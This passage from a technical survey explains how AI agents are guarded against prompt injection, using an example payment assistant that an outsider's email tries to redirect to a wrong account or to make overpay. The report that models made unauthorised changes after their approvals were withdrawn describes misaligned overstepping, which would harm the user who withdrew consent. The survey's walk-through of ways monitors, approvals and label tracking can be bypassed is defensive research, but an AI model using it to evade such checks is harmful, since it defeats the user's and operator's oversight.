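| `delete_email(...)` | Denied | No permission mentions it |

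Agenra deducts each call from the quota before the tool runs and never restores it. If the bank's reply to a payment request is lost, it is unclear whether the money moved, and restoring the quota would let the model pay again. A payment that did fail therefore needs a new permission.

### How a wider permission can break a task

Quotas make permissions depend on one another. Shivakumar and colleagues illustrate this with a task that may delete two objects once each, but it can also happen with payments. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to pay two suppliers, Northwind and Eastgate, once each. The policy lists a permission for one payment to Eastgate, then a permission for one payment to Northwind. For each call, Agenra searches the list from the top and deducts the call from the first matching permission that has quota left.

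Somebody now widens the Eastgate permission so that it covers either supplier. This looks harmless, since it removes nothing:

| Payments, in order | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Eastgate, Northwind | Allowed | Allowed |
| Northwind, Eastgate | Allowed | Second payment denied |
| Northwind, Northwind | Second payment denied | Allowed |

When the assistant pays Northwind first, the monitor uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only Northwind, so the monitor blocks the legitimate payment to Eastgate but would allow a forbidden second payment to Northwind. Testing only with Eastgate paid first would have missed both problems.

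A cleverer rule for choosing which permission to use up does not help in general. For example, one permission might cover payments to Northwind or Eastgate and another payments to Northwind or a third supplier, with each usable once. If the assistant pays Northwind, the monitor must choose which permission to use up before the next call arrives, and that call may need the one it chose.

Someone who edits such a policy therefore has to check both that every legitimate sequence still works and that no forbidden sequence has become possible. Adding a second Northwind permission to the end of the original list keeps the legitimate sequences working but allows a forbidden one. Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker that tests only whether required sequences still work. They wrote 51 policy changes, and the checker certified all 21 that preserved every required sequence and none of the 30 that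 did not. For Dana's payments, the simplest precaution is to give each supplier its own permission and quota, with no overlap, though this would not suit a budget that two departments share on purpose.

### Permissions that a model reads from the request

Someone has to write the policy above for each task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. Dana will not write a new policy for every invoice, but a model can, as in *Trident*, provided that it writes the policy before anyone outside the firm can influence it.

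In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a separate model receives only the authenticated request and a reviewed list of tools, and turns them into permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, its effect, a limit on the number of uses, and a source for every argument. An argument may have to equal a value in the request or in a trusted record, or come from a named tool's output. The agent may choose an argument freely only where the reviewed list marks it as carrying no authority.

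For Dana's request, the model might produce a permission for one `pay` call, with the account taken from `find_supplier` and the amount from `read_inbox`. The monitor checks each call against this permission without using a language model. It is a kind of Petri net, a mathematical model in which tokens sit in "places" and an action can occur only when the right tokens are available. Permissions and tool outputs occupy different places, so an email can supply a value for an argument but can never create a permission token. The monitor rejects `pay(X, 1240)` because X did not appear in the supplier lookup.

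The monitor checks the call and reserves the single use in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous calls cannot both take it. ToolFence has a more lenient rule than Agenra for failed calls. It restores the use if it can confirm that nothing happened, and keeps the use reserved if the outcome is unknown.

The fixed rules can allow unsafe calls if the permissions they apply are wrong. As with a badly written CaMeL program, the model might take the account from `read_inbox`, and account X would then pass the check. A firm can reduce this risk by specifying the source of sensitive arguments itself and letting the model fill in the rest.

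Some designs also treat a wrong argument more leniently than a wrong tool. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a program that doesn't use a language model compares each call with a graph of the planned steps. It blocks the call if the tool isn't in the plan or is called out of order. If the tool is right but an argument falls outside the permitted scope, as in `pay(X, 1240)`, the program only flags the call.

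### SARA's review of individual calls

A model can also judge the calls themselves once the agent has started reading outside text. SARA, the system from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, works this way. It defines a violation as execution without permission, and keeps three records in order to decide what has permission:

- A contract drawn from the user's request, listing the permitted effects, operations and targets, and any arguments that the user gave.
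- Action origins, which record the tool calls and arguments that outside text has proposed.
- An audited history of calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded.

When `read_inbox` returns, a model called the Action Probe examines the output without seeing Dana's request. It looks for text that proposes an action one of the tools could perform, whether or not the text seems malicious. The outsider's email proposes such an action, so SARA records that outside text proposed X as the account for `pay`. From then on, the run counts as exposed, and every call that changes something outside the agent goes through a full review.

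SARA allows `pay(X, 1240)` only if the payment is within Dana's contract, earlier successful calls support it, and every argument has its own support. An argument has support if the user's request or the audited history establishes it, or if it is a harmless default. If outside text first proposed a value, only the user's request can support it, so repeating the value doesn't authorise it. Neither Dana's request nor the contract establishes X, so SARA rejects the call and tells the agent why, and the agent can plan again.

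Invoices are difficult for this scheme because they are themselves requests for payment. The Action Probe may record 1,240 as an amount that outside text proposed, just as it recorded X. The correct payment then goes through only if the reviewer decides that "pay today's invoice" already establishes the invoice's amount, which requires interpreting Dana's sentence rather than comparing two values.

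The opposite mistake is worse, because if the Action Probe finds no proposed action anywhere in a run, SARA never starts the full review and the agent's calls run by default. If the outsider uses the earlier false statement that Northwind's account is now X, the invoice in the same inbox would probably still trigger the review, but X might have no recorded origin. X also appears in the output of a call that SARA allowed, so the history could count as support for it. Whether SARA rejects the payment would then depend on how the reviewer interprets Dana's request.

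SARA's rules for keeping the records and combining the judgements are fixed, but the judgements are a model's. The four systems divide the work as follows:

| System | Source of the task's permissions | Check on an ordinary call | What a model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | The operator's configuration | Fixed rules | Nothing |
| Agenra | A policy that the application installs | Fixed rules | Nothing in the monitor |
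| ToolFence | The request, before the agent reads outside text | Fixed rules | The initial permissions and any missing ones |
| SARA | A contract drawn from the request | Model judgements, combined by fixed rules | What outside text proposes, and whether a call has support |

ToolFence breaks Mellafe Zuvic's condition that no policy may come from a model. The condition exists because an injection that can corrupt a call could also corrupt its permission. This reason is weaker for permissions that a model writes before the agent opens the inbox, but it applies fully to permissions that a model adds later.

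### Steps the agent adds to its own plan

Suppose `find_supplier("Northwind")` returns nothing because the firm filed the supplier under its legal name. The assistant then tries to search the company register, a step nobody anticipated.

In ToolFence, the monitor denies the call and records it as a proposal. A model isolated from the agent's conversation then reviews whether the step is necessary for Dana's request. If it approves, the controller adds a permission with the exact arguments and a limited number of uses. The agent has to make the call again, and the monitor checks it like any other. Untrusted text can still reach the reviewer, because the agent may have copied the proposal's arguments from an outsider's email. ToolFence also keeps the form of approved permissions between sessions, though not their values. This halved the number of reviews in Li and colleagues' tests, but it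 also allows one overly broad approval to affect later tasks.

Zhu and Wang do not let a new step add any authority. The user, or a policy service that the firm trusts, first approves a structured contract for the whole task. Whenever the agent creates, replaces or delegates a subgoal, it must submit evidence that the subgoal stays within that contract. Let *K* be the set of action sequences that could follow if the subgoal became active, *K*ₚ the set that its parent goal allows, and *L*ₜ the set that the contract still permits after the actions *t* that have already happened. The central condition is

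*K* ⊆ *K*ₚ ∩ *L*ₜ.

This resembles the condition for passing credentials down a chain of agents, but it applies to sequences of calls rather than single calls. It can therefore forbid a payment before a delivery check and allow the same payment afterwards.

Completing the new subgoal must also achieve what the parent goal needed. Suppose the payment has to wait for the warehouse to confirm delivery, and the warehouse's system is down. The agent replaces "the warehouse confirms delivery" with "Northwind says it has delivered". The agent is allowed to read Northwind's emails, so a check on individual calls finds nothing wrong. But Northwind's statement does not establish what the contract requires, so the checker rejects the new subgoal before the agent can act on it.

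The checker returns one of four results. It allows the change if the evidence is complete, and denies it if it finds a definite violation. If it cannot decide, the result is "indeterminate". If the policy or the relevant facts have changed since the agent prepared the evidence, the result is "reauthorize", and someone has to repeat the check against the current versions. The agent can continue only if the checker allows the change.

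In 96 test cases, half of them with a plan that had drifted from its task, the mechanism prevented every forbidden outcome and completed all 48 legitimate tasks. Zhu and Wang wrote those tasks in a fixed vocabulary of effects and states, and leave it to others to translate ordinary language into that vocabulary. If Dana's contract does not mention the company register, the search needs a new contract. ToolFence might approve the search without asking anyone, but that would mean trusting another model's judgement.

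### What a human approval covers

When the rules don't determine whether to allow a call, systems usually ask a person. The protection this gives depends first on what the person approves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval in 15 systems. Most ask about a single command or call, but some ask about a whole plan or about a tool in general. If Dana approves `pay` in general, that approval also covers a payment to account X.

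*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approval flaws in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have since fixed all of these flaws. In 12 cases, the product did something that the approval had never covered. Cursor, for example, showed the user a command but left out some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw, for example, ran a script that somebody had rewritten after it was approved.

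An approval for Dana's payment should therefore work only once and record the tool, every argument and the facts that Dana relied on, such as the current supplier record. Agenra's approvals cover the exact call and the particular stored values in it. If the agent produces an identical value another way, it needs a new approval. The monitor marks the approval as used before the tool runs. An approval cannot override the rest of the policy, so Dana could not accidentally approve a payment to an account that the policy forbids.

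The software also has to match each approval to the right call. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Google's Agent Development Kit once failed to compare a confirmation with the arguments of the original call. An attacker who could insert events into the session's history could forge a confirmation and run tools nobody had approved. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval component matches decisions to waiting calls by their position in a list, while OpenAI's equivalent uses the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, which is safer.

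### Approval fatigue

Exact approvals require more prompts, and people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, in which people caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

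Anthropic has largely replaced these prompts with a model that reviews each action. In the same test, the model blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is large. The model still let 116 dangerous commands through. Where a fixed rule can describe the danger, as with payments to accounts outside the supplier records, the firm should use the rule and reserve human and model review for dangers that a rule can't describe.

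Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A history of approvals is therefore poor evidence of what a user wants, and a system that learns permissions from it may be relying on approvals the user gave out of fatigue.

Many approval prompts also give people too little information to judge the call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files.

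Doshi and colleagues would ask the user only about ambiguous or high-stakes actions, and let fixed rules allow or block the rest. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that each question restate the user's intent, name the exact action, describe what the action and earlier steps would together cause, and make claims the user can check. Instead of "Allow `pay`?", Dana might see, "You asked to pay Northwind. This sends 1,240 euros to account X. Northwind's account on file is N." Ordinary code can fill in all three statements from the request, the call and the supplier record, so the outsider can't influence the wording.

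People seem to pay more attention to plans. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, though they may be objecting to the approach rather than to a danger they see. A plan leaves out values the agent has not yet found. Dana could approve "pay Northwind's account on file" as a plan, and the monitor could then require the eventual call to match it.

### Between the check and the payment

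Suppose Dana approves `pay(N, 1240)` at ten o'clock and withdraws the approval at five past, while the assistant is waiting for another tool. If the monitor checked the approval at ten and does not look again, the payment goes through. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the final check should happen at the moment when the effect becomes permanent, and calls this commit-time authorization. At that moment, the system needs a justification with five parts:

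- a grant that is still in force and names this exact effect;
- the facts on which the grant depended, all still current;
- the completion of any earlier steps that the payment had to wait for;
- a match between the request and the effect that the grant names;
- a route that nobody has cancelled, such as a task that is still active.

All five must belong to the same justification. Suppose Dana approves the payment when Northwind's record is at version 7. Someone then adds a note about a dispute, which makes it version 8. Dana approves the payment again with the dispute in mind, then withdraws the second approval but forgets the first. If a system tests each part separately, both tests pass, because the first approval is still in force and the second was based on the current record. Commit-time authorization refuses the payment because the first approval depends on an outdated record and Dana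 has withdrawn the second.

The check and the effect must also happen as one indivisible step. If the firm's payment service stores both the approvals and the payment orders, it can lock them, check the justification and record the order in a single database transaction. If a different service keeps the approvals, no single lock covers both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a short-lived reservation that the approval service issues for one exact effect. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same transaction that records the order.

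A reservation reopens a small gap, because it stays valid until it expires even if Dana withdraws the approval in the meantime. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock may be wrong by up to ε, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. The bank adds another gap because it does not check Dana's approvals. Once the payment service has sent the order, stopping the money depends on whatever recall procedure the bank offers.

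Santos-Grueiro's experiments give little support for telling the agent the rule and letting it check for changes, though that would be simpler. Five models carried out office and software tasks under instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, something changed midway without notice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of those runs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30, sometimes when one of their ordinary tools would have revealed what had happened. With timely notice, the counts fell to one and zero.

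When the models instead had a tool for looking up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and made two unauthorised changes. Sonnet used it in 12 runs and made 22 unauthorised changes. Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, prevented such changes whether or not the model looked up the status, and typically added less than a millisecond to each request.

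## Proving that the rule holds

How to prove something about an agent depends on the claim. Compare two claims about Dana's assistant:

- No call runs without passing the check.
- Untrusted text never changes which calls run.

One log that contains an unchecked payment is enough to disprove the first claim. The second claim is about the difference between two runs, so no single log can prove or disprove it.

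### Every call passes the check

The first claim has a short proof. Let *s* be the host's state, which includes the policy and a log of the calls that have run. At each step, the model proposes a call *c* and the host computes Check(*s*, *c*). If the result is true, the host logs *c* and runs it. Otherwise it refuses. The claim is that, after any number of steps, every call in the log passed the check in the state the host was in when it checked that call.

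The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

1. Before the first step, the log is empty, so it contains no call that failed the check.
2. Suppose the claim holds after *n* steps, and the model then proposes *c*. If Check(*s*, *c*) is false, the log stays the same and the claim still holds. If it is true, the host adds *c*, which has just passed, to a log whose other calls passed earlier. Either way, the claim holds after *n* + 1 steps.

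The model appears in this proof only as the source of the call *c*, so the proof holds however the model chose *c*, even if the model obeys every email or was trained by an attacker. As with any reference monitor, the host must prevent the model from bypassing the check or altering the check or its records.

The same method proves more specific limits. Let *u* be the number of payments in the log, and let the check allow a payment only if *u* = 0. Then *u* ≤ 1 after every step, so the assistant can never pay twice.

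The correspondence formula for the rule is also a claim about each individual run. The induction proves the rule if the check tests exactly the formula's conditions. If the check instead approximates *covers* with, for example, a list of approved accounts, the induction proves only that every payment the assistant makes goes to an account on the list.

### Comparing two runs

Suppose the assistant puts off Northwind's payment whenever an outsider's email claims that Northwind is insolvent. The log shows no payment if such an email arrives, and `pay(N, 1240)` otherwise. Both logs comply with the rule, which allows the payment but does not require it, so the outsider's influence is visible only when someone compares the two.

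Noninterference rules out such influence. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two datastores, and write *d*₁ =_T *d*₂ if all their trusted data is the same. The supplier records then match, but the inboxes may differ. Let *r*(*d*) be the list of payments the assistant makes when it starts from *d*, with the account for each payment but not the amount. For Dana's request, noninterference requires:

*d*₁ =_T *d*₂  ⇒  *r*(*d*₁) = *r*(*d*₂).

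*r* omits the amount because the untrusted invoice is supposed to determine it. If *r* included the amount, the definition would forbid the assistant from paying whatever amount the invoice listed. Whoever writes the definition must therefore decide which parts of a call untrusted text may affect.

Language models also choose their outputs partly at random, so the assistant might pay in only one of two runs with the same inbox. Probabilistic noninterference therefore compares the probabilities of the possible results. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a finite number of runs cannot conclusively prove even a violation, since a difference between samples may be due to chance.

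The evidence needed to check the rule affects the choice between its definitions. Instruction Integrity requires an authorised instruction to have caused the call, and finding out whether an email caused a payment means asking what would have happened without the email. If the rule is defined as no execution without permission, an investigator needs to examine only the run in question.

### What FIDES guarantees

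For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive for FIDES. It would essentially forbid any call that might change public data once the assistant had made a call that might read secrets. They chose a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which holds the sequence of tool calls fixed. Let *g* be the combined effect of those calls on the datastore, and write *d*₁ =_L *d*₂ if two datastores contain the same public data. Explicit secrecy requires:

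*d*₁ =_L *d*₂  ⇒  *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂).

Explicit secrecy forbids calls that move secrets into public data, but it allows secrets to affect which calls the assistant makes. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to check the firm's bank balance and postpone a meeting with Northwind if it is below 10,000 euros. The message to Northwind contains no figure, but anyone who knows Dana's instruction can infer something about the balance from it.

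The definition, as Costa and colleagues write it, also misses a more direct leak, because the arguments of each call are fixed parts of *g*. If the model reads a balance of 8,000 euros and writes the figure in an email, *g* sends "8,000" whatever balance *d*₂ contains, so the two public results match and the condition holds. FIDES itself is stricter than the definition here and can still block the email, because the secrecy label on the balance stays with everything the model writes after reading it.

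For integrity, FIDES can require every label on a consequential call to be trusted before the call executes. If the labels are correct, the induction above shows that no consequential call executes when untrusted data could have shaped its tool or arguments. This guarantee still covers only single runs. As in the earlier example of labels spreading through storage, an update to Northwind's supplier record can make account N untrusted and block the next day's payment. An outsider whose email prompts such an update therefore decides whether Northwind gets paid, even though every call that executes passes the check.

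### LLMbda's conversations

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove a form of noninterference for agents in general. They credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for its own agent loop, though the property that Costa and colleagues formally defined in 2025 was explicit secrecy. Their own theorem covers every program in LLMbda, the small formal language that reproduced CaMeL's design in an earlier example. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which programs consist of functions and their applications. The additions include:

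- `@e` sends *e* to the model as a prompt and returns the response, which may be data or code for the program to run.
- `fork e` saves the current conversation, runs *e*, restores the saved conversation and keeps only the result.
- `clear` empties the current conversation.
- `assert l e` stops the program unless the label on *e* may flow to *l*.

As in FIDES, each value and the conversation as a whole carry labels. If the model responds with code, that code runs under the conversation's label, so its results are at least as restricted as the text the model had read.

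In simplified notation, part of Dana's task might look like this:

```
let total = fork (let _ = clear in
    @("Total of today's Northwind invoice: " + inbox)) in
pay supplier.account total
```

The program saves the main conversation, starts an empty one and sends the emails to the model there. This second conversation is now untrusted, and so is `total`. When the fork ends, the program restores the main conversation with its trusted label and without the emails. The `pay` function can begin with an `assert` that accepts only a trusted account.

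FIDES and CaMeL build this split between a privileged and a quarantined model into their architectures. In LLMbda, one line of a program creates the split, and the theorem would still protect a program that organised its conversations differently.

LLMbda also keeps a label for why the program reached its current point. Suppose a program sends the model the prompt "Pay suppliers immediately" if an email contains the word "urgent". The programmer wrote the prompt, but an outsider decided whether the model receives it. If the main conversation is trusted, the interpreter stops the program.

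Relabelling the conversation as untrusted and continuing is not enough, because when the email isn't urgent, the program skips the prompt and nothing relabels the conversation. The conversation would then count as trusted even though the email had determined what was left out of it. Stopping the program avoids this problem but gives the outsider some control over whether the program finishes.

### The theorem

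Let *C* be a conversation, *e* a program and *m* a label. An observer at level *m* can see only data whose label may flow to *m*. In Dana's case, *m* is "trusted". We write *C*₀ ∼ₘ *C*₁ if this observer cannot tell the two conversations apart, and *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁ if the observer cannot tell the two programs apart. Two versions of Dana's program that contain different outside emails satisfy *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁.

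Let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probability of each final result that the observer can distinguish. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program never produces a result, which includes runs that the interpreter stops.

Garby and colleagues call μ₀ and μ₁ *compatible*, written μ₀ ⌣ μ₁, if there is a third function ω that is at least as large as both for every result and still adds up to at most 1. Their theorem holds for every label *m* and every program that does not use endorsement:

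*C*₀ ∼ₘ *C*₁ and *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁  ⇒  μ₀ ⌣ μ₁.

They call this termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Some invented figures show what it rules out. Suppose the account that receives the money is part of the trusted result:

| Outside email | Pays N | Pays X | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Emails A and B are compatible, because ω can assign 0.9 to paying N. B makes the program fail more often but never redirects the money. A and C are incompatible, since ω would have to assign at least 0.9 to N and 0.5 to X, which adds up to 1.4. By the theorem, no program can behave in the first way with email A and in the third way with email C.

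If a program always finishes, both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and compatibility implies that they are equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most the average probability that the program doesn't finish. If the program fails to finish in 1% of runs with either email, switching emails can change the probability of paying N by at most one percentage point.

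Termination needs this exemption because untrusted data can affect whether the interpreter stops a program to enforce the labels, and whether a program runs forever. Most work on information flow makes the same exemption. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but this definition was wrong. Suppose a program pays N or X with equal probability, and an email stops every run that would pay X. The share of finished runs that pay N rises from a half to one, even though the email only stopped some runs.

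The exemption can matter a good deal in practice. Suppose a badly written program chooses N with probability 0.6 and X with probability 0.4. One email makes it stop before finishing whenever it has chosen X, so it pays N with probability 0.6. Another makes it stop before finishing whenever it has chosen N, so it pays X with probability 0.4. These results are compatible because they add up to 1, yet the outsider has decided which account every finished run pays. If somebody restarts the program until it finishes, the second email sends the money to X every time.

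Such restarts are dangerous only when they happen outside the system that tracks the labels. If the restart loop is part of the LLMbda program, the theorem covers it too, so a loop that nearly always finished could not pay N when given one email and X when given another.

**The proof.** Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips any computation as soon as its label is one the observer cannot see and puts an empty value in its place. They show that skipping never lowers the probability of a visible result, since a skipped computation can no longer make the program fail. They also show that two programs that look alike to the observer give exactly the same results when run this way. If ω₀ and ω₁ are the results with skipping, then

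μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁,

so the shared function is the ω that compatibility requires. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, has checked every step.

The interpreter is also a Lean program. A further theorem shows that it produces results with the probabilities given by the definition, assuming that each model response is drawn at random, independently of everything except the current conversation. A provider that let one conversation affect another through a hidden memory would break this assumption. The theorem needs no assumption about how well the model resists injected instructions.

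The proof assumes that every tool and data source is part of the program. Garby and colleagues describe this as a limitation, because the real bank and mail server are not written in LLMbda.

### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

Garby and colleagues found several places where CaMeL's tags do not reflect what influenced a value. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and its developers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

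One gap in CaMeL's tracking involves branches that the program does not take. When a condition depends on secret data, CaMeL tags the variables that change in the chosen branch. But a variable can also reveal something by staying the same. Suppose a program changes a flag only if the firm's balance is above 10,000 euros. When the balance is lower, the flag keeps its old value and its public tag, so a later step can use it to decide whether to send an email outside the firm. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. This is why LLMbda stops a program that tries to change a less restricted conversation inside a more restricted branch.

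The loop around CaMeL's interpreter leaves another gap. If a generated program fails, ordinary Python code asks the model for a new one and starts again without the previous labels. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Over many attempts, an attacker could recover the whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages it returns to the model, but this gives no formal guarantee.

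Garby and colleagues put their own agent's loop inside LLMbda. The agent first practises on an artificial copy of the environment, where every tool response is trusted. It sees real data only after it has settled on a program. This also prevents it from repeating a real payment when a later step fails.

They also found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserts it into fixed text. This would be more serious for Dana than losing one bit. If a program built the account number this way from the outsider's email, a check that accepts only trusted accounts could let the payment through.

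### Endorsement without leaking secrets

LLMbda programs carry out endorsement with a construct called `endorse`. To limit the damage, Garby and colleagues split each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part. If a program endorses a value *v* with label ⟨*i*, *s*⟩ at a new integrity level *i*′, the result has the label

*pc* ⊔ ⟨*i*′, *s*⟩,

where *pc* records what led the program to that point. The confidentiality part *s* stays the same. If *pc* is untrusted, the result is untrusted too, so code that the model wrote after reading the outsider's email cannot make its own output trusted.

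The second theorem covers programs that use endorsement. The guarantee still holds for an observer who ignores integrity and distinguishes data only by how secret it is, whatever the attacker writes or the program endorses. For example, Dana's assistant can endorse an invoice total without making the firm's bank balance public.

The theorem gives no similar protection for integrity. If the program endorses an account number from the outsider's email, the assistant can pay X while both theorems still hold. This happened in two of Garby and colleagues' benchmark runs, where the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

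### Agenra and LeanGuard

Labels cannot establish that Dana may order a payment or has ordered only one. Agenra's Lean core deals with such questions. From a fresh task, Shivakumar and colleagues prove by induction that each call the monitor admits has these properties:

- Both the task's policy and the application's ceiling permit every declared effect of the call.
- No permission has exceeded its quota.
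- Every filled placeholder got its value from a successful call to the lookup that the policy names. Once the monitor has invalidated a placeholder, it stays invalid for the rest of the task.

If the policy allows one payment to `@supplier`, these results rule out a second payment and any payment to an account that the lookup did not return. A further theorem shows that each approval permits at most one attempt at the exact call approved, even if the tool then fails.

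Agenra can also require an argument to come from a particular tool. The monitor traces the value's record back through the run, so an identical value from another source does not qualify. Lean checks this result in full for the deployed code, but it checks only parts of the proof about permissions, lookups and approvals. Shivakumar and colleagues also prove a limit on where private data can go, but say it falls short of noninterference because tools might read data secretly or reveal it through their timing.

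The proofs assume that the host processes one call at a time and that the tools have only their declared effects. Python code translates the policy, passes calls to Lean and runs the tools, and nobody has proved that code correct. If it ran a different call from the one Lean had checked, the theorems would not apply. The agent's access goes through an interface inside a single Python process, which cannot confine arbitrary Python code. If Dana's assistant had a code interpreter, the firm would have to run the interpreter outside that process.

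Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, prove that a monitor applies its written policy correctly. A LeanGuard policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions, which can refer to earlier events. One requirement for Dana might be that `find_supplier("Northwind")` has at some time returned the account in the call. The monitor admits a call exactly when

- at least one permit applies and is satisfied,
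- every requirement that applies is satisfied,
- no prohibition applies, and
- the monitor evaluated all of these without an error.

The last condition prevents a call from being allowed because information is missing. Suppose the policy requires that the firm has not already paid the invoice. If the payment record is unavailable, a carelessly written program might find no earlier payment and allow the new one. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and refuses the call.

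A separate definition in temporal logic specifies what a policy means. Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every possible history, the monitor's program gives the answer this definition requires. Lean checks the proof when the policy is built, so the monitor doesn't need a new proof for each call.

The proof rules out a bug in the program that applies the policy, but not a mistake in the policy. For the experiments, a language-model authoring tool drafted the policies, and people then reviewed and corrected them. This would violate Mellafe Zuvic's condition that no part of a policy may come from a model. The proof also depends on an adapter accurately reporting the state of the outside systems, and on every consequential call passing through the monitor.

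LeanGuard's theorem covers whether a matching, unused confirmation exists, but not whether the user gave it. In the experiments, another model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect records of consent. If a record wrongly showed that Dana had agreed to a payment, the monitor would treat it as genuine.

Lean can also search for a corrected version of a refused call and prove that the policy allows it. When Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 calls that had been refused because of incorrect arguments, Lean found an allowed correction for 88 of them. Somebody first has to define which changes preserve the user's intention. If `pay(N, 50000)` is over Dana's limit, `pay(N, 5000)` may be allowed, but Dana may not want to pay 5,000 euros.

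### Why auditing a tool in advance is not enough

A firm that approves each tool before installing it may still need checks during a run. Li and colleagues show why with a mail skill whose code always calls `send_email(body)` and whose written instructions tell the model how to compose the body. Two versions of the skill have identical code and interfaces, but one asks for a fixed template and the other asks the model to copy a password into the message.

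Li and colleagues consider a gate that examines a skill in advance and either keeps or removes the check on its outgoing messages. The gate is sound if it never removes the check from a skill that can leak secrets. They assume that the evidence available to the gate leads to the same judgement for a safe skill and a leaking one, and that the attacker can find a situation in which the leaking skill leaks. The gate must then make the same decision for both. Removing the check from the leaking skill would make the gate unsound, so a sound gate has to keep the check for both.

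The argument depends on the assumption that the evidence cannot distinguish the two skills. A reviewer who reads the instructions would notice a plain request to copy a password, so the argument applies to that reviewer only if the attacker can word the request so that the reviewer misses it. Analysing a program's code may be enough if the code completely determines what the program sends. Skills are harder to audit because their behaviour also depends on the model and the rest of the conversation.

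Li and colleagues check tool calls immediately before they run, when the actual arguments and the user's request are both available. Their system, PACE, looks for recorded paths from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect, and compares the call's effects with the permissions in the request. They use noninterference as a standard for comparison and do not claim that PACE achieves it. Their guarantees cover only the paths and effects represented in PACE's records.

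The guarantees also apply to a different version from the one tested. The certified version keeps every block that the path check requires and checks the final call again. The tested version may restore a blocked call if its effects appear authorised, and may run a repaired call without another check. Good test results for this version are not evidence that it has the certified version's guarantees.

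### A correct proof and a wrong payment

Suppose a monitor enforces the earlier Agenra policy for Dana's request. The policy allows one payment of at most 2,000 euros to the account that `find_supplier("Northwind")` returned.

The outsider sends an email in Northwind's name with a "corrected" total of 1,900 euros, and the model outputs `pay(N, 1900)`. The account is right, the amount is in range and this is the first payment, so the monitor allows it and the firm overpays by 660 euros. The induction proof is still correct, because every payment that ran passed the check. The policy does not require the amount to come from today's invoice.

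Even if the firm required the amount to come from `read_total`, a tool that extracts the total from a message, the model could use that tool on the forged email, and 1,900 would then meet the requirement.

Shivakumar and colleagues found the same problem in their example, in which an agent emails a report after a tool has removed the private fields. Without a rule about where the text came from, the monitor also allowed unrelated public text. When they required the text to come from the cleaning tool, the monitor still accepted an attacker's text that the agent had put through that tool, so they needed another rule about the tool's input. In Dana's case, the corresponding rule would require `read_total` to receive the real invoice, so the firm also needs a reliable way to decide which message that is.

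Agenra's checker for policy changes cannot catch such mistakes, because it tests only whether required sequences still work. Before a policy goes into use, Agenra can also search for forbidden outcomes by trying every sequence of calls up to a chosen length, using the developer's list of possible tool results. A proof in Lean shows that a completed search finds every state reachable within those limits. The search also looks for at least one useful outcome, because a policy that refuses everything would pass a check for wrong payments.

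However, somebody must define a wrong payment for the search. If they define it as any payment to an account other than N, the search will miss the overpayment. It will also miss the overpayment if none of the supplied results contains a forged total.

### The trusted base

The trusted base consists of the components and assumptions that must be correct for a proof to apply to the real system. The table compares the systems above and CommitGate. Santos-Grueiro used Lean to prove that a payment service following CommitGate's model accepts a payment only with one complete, current justification. The row for PACE describes the certified version. None of the six systems proves that its policy matches what Dana meant.

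| System | Labels and facts | Turning the request into a policy | Tool behaviour | Glue code | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | The label on every data source | The firm's policy for each tool; Dana's messages count as trusted | Honest descriptions; complete lists of what each tool reads and changes | The planner and the policy engine | Outside the formal model |
| LLMbda | The labels that the tool library assigns | The checks in the tool library and any endorsements in the model's plan | Tools behave like the functions in the program | Lean and the code that contacts the model | Endorsements take this role |
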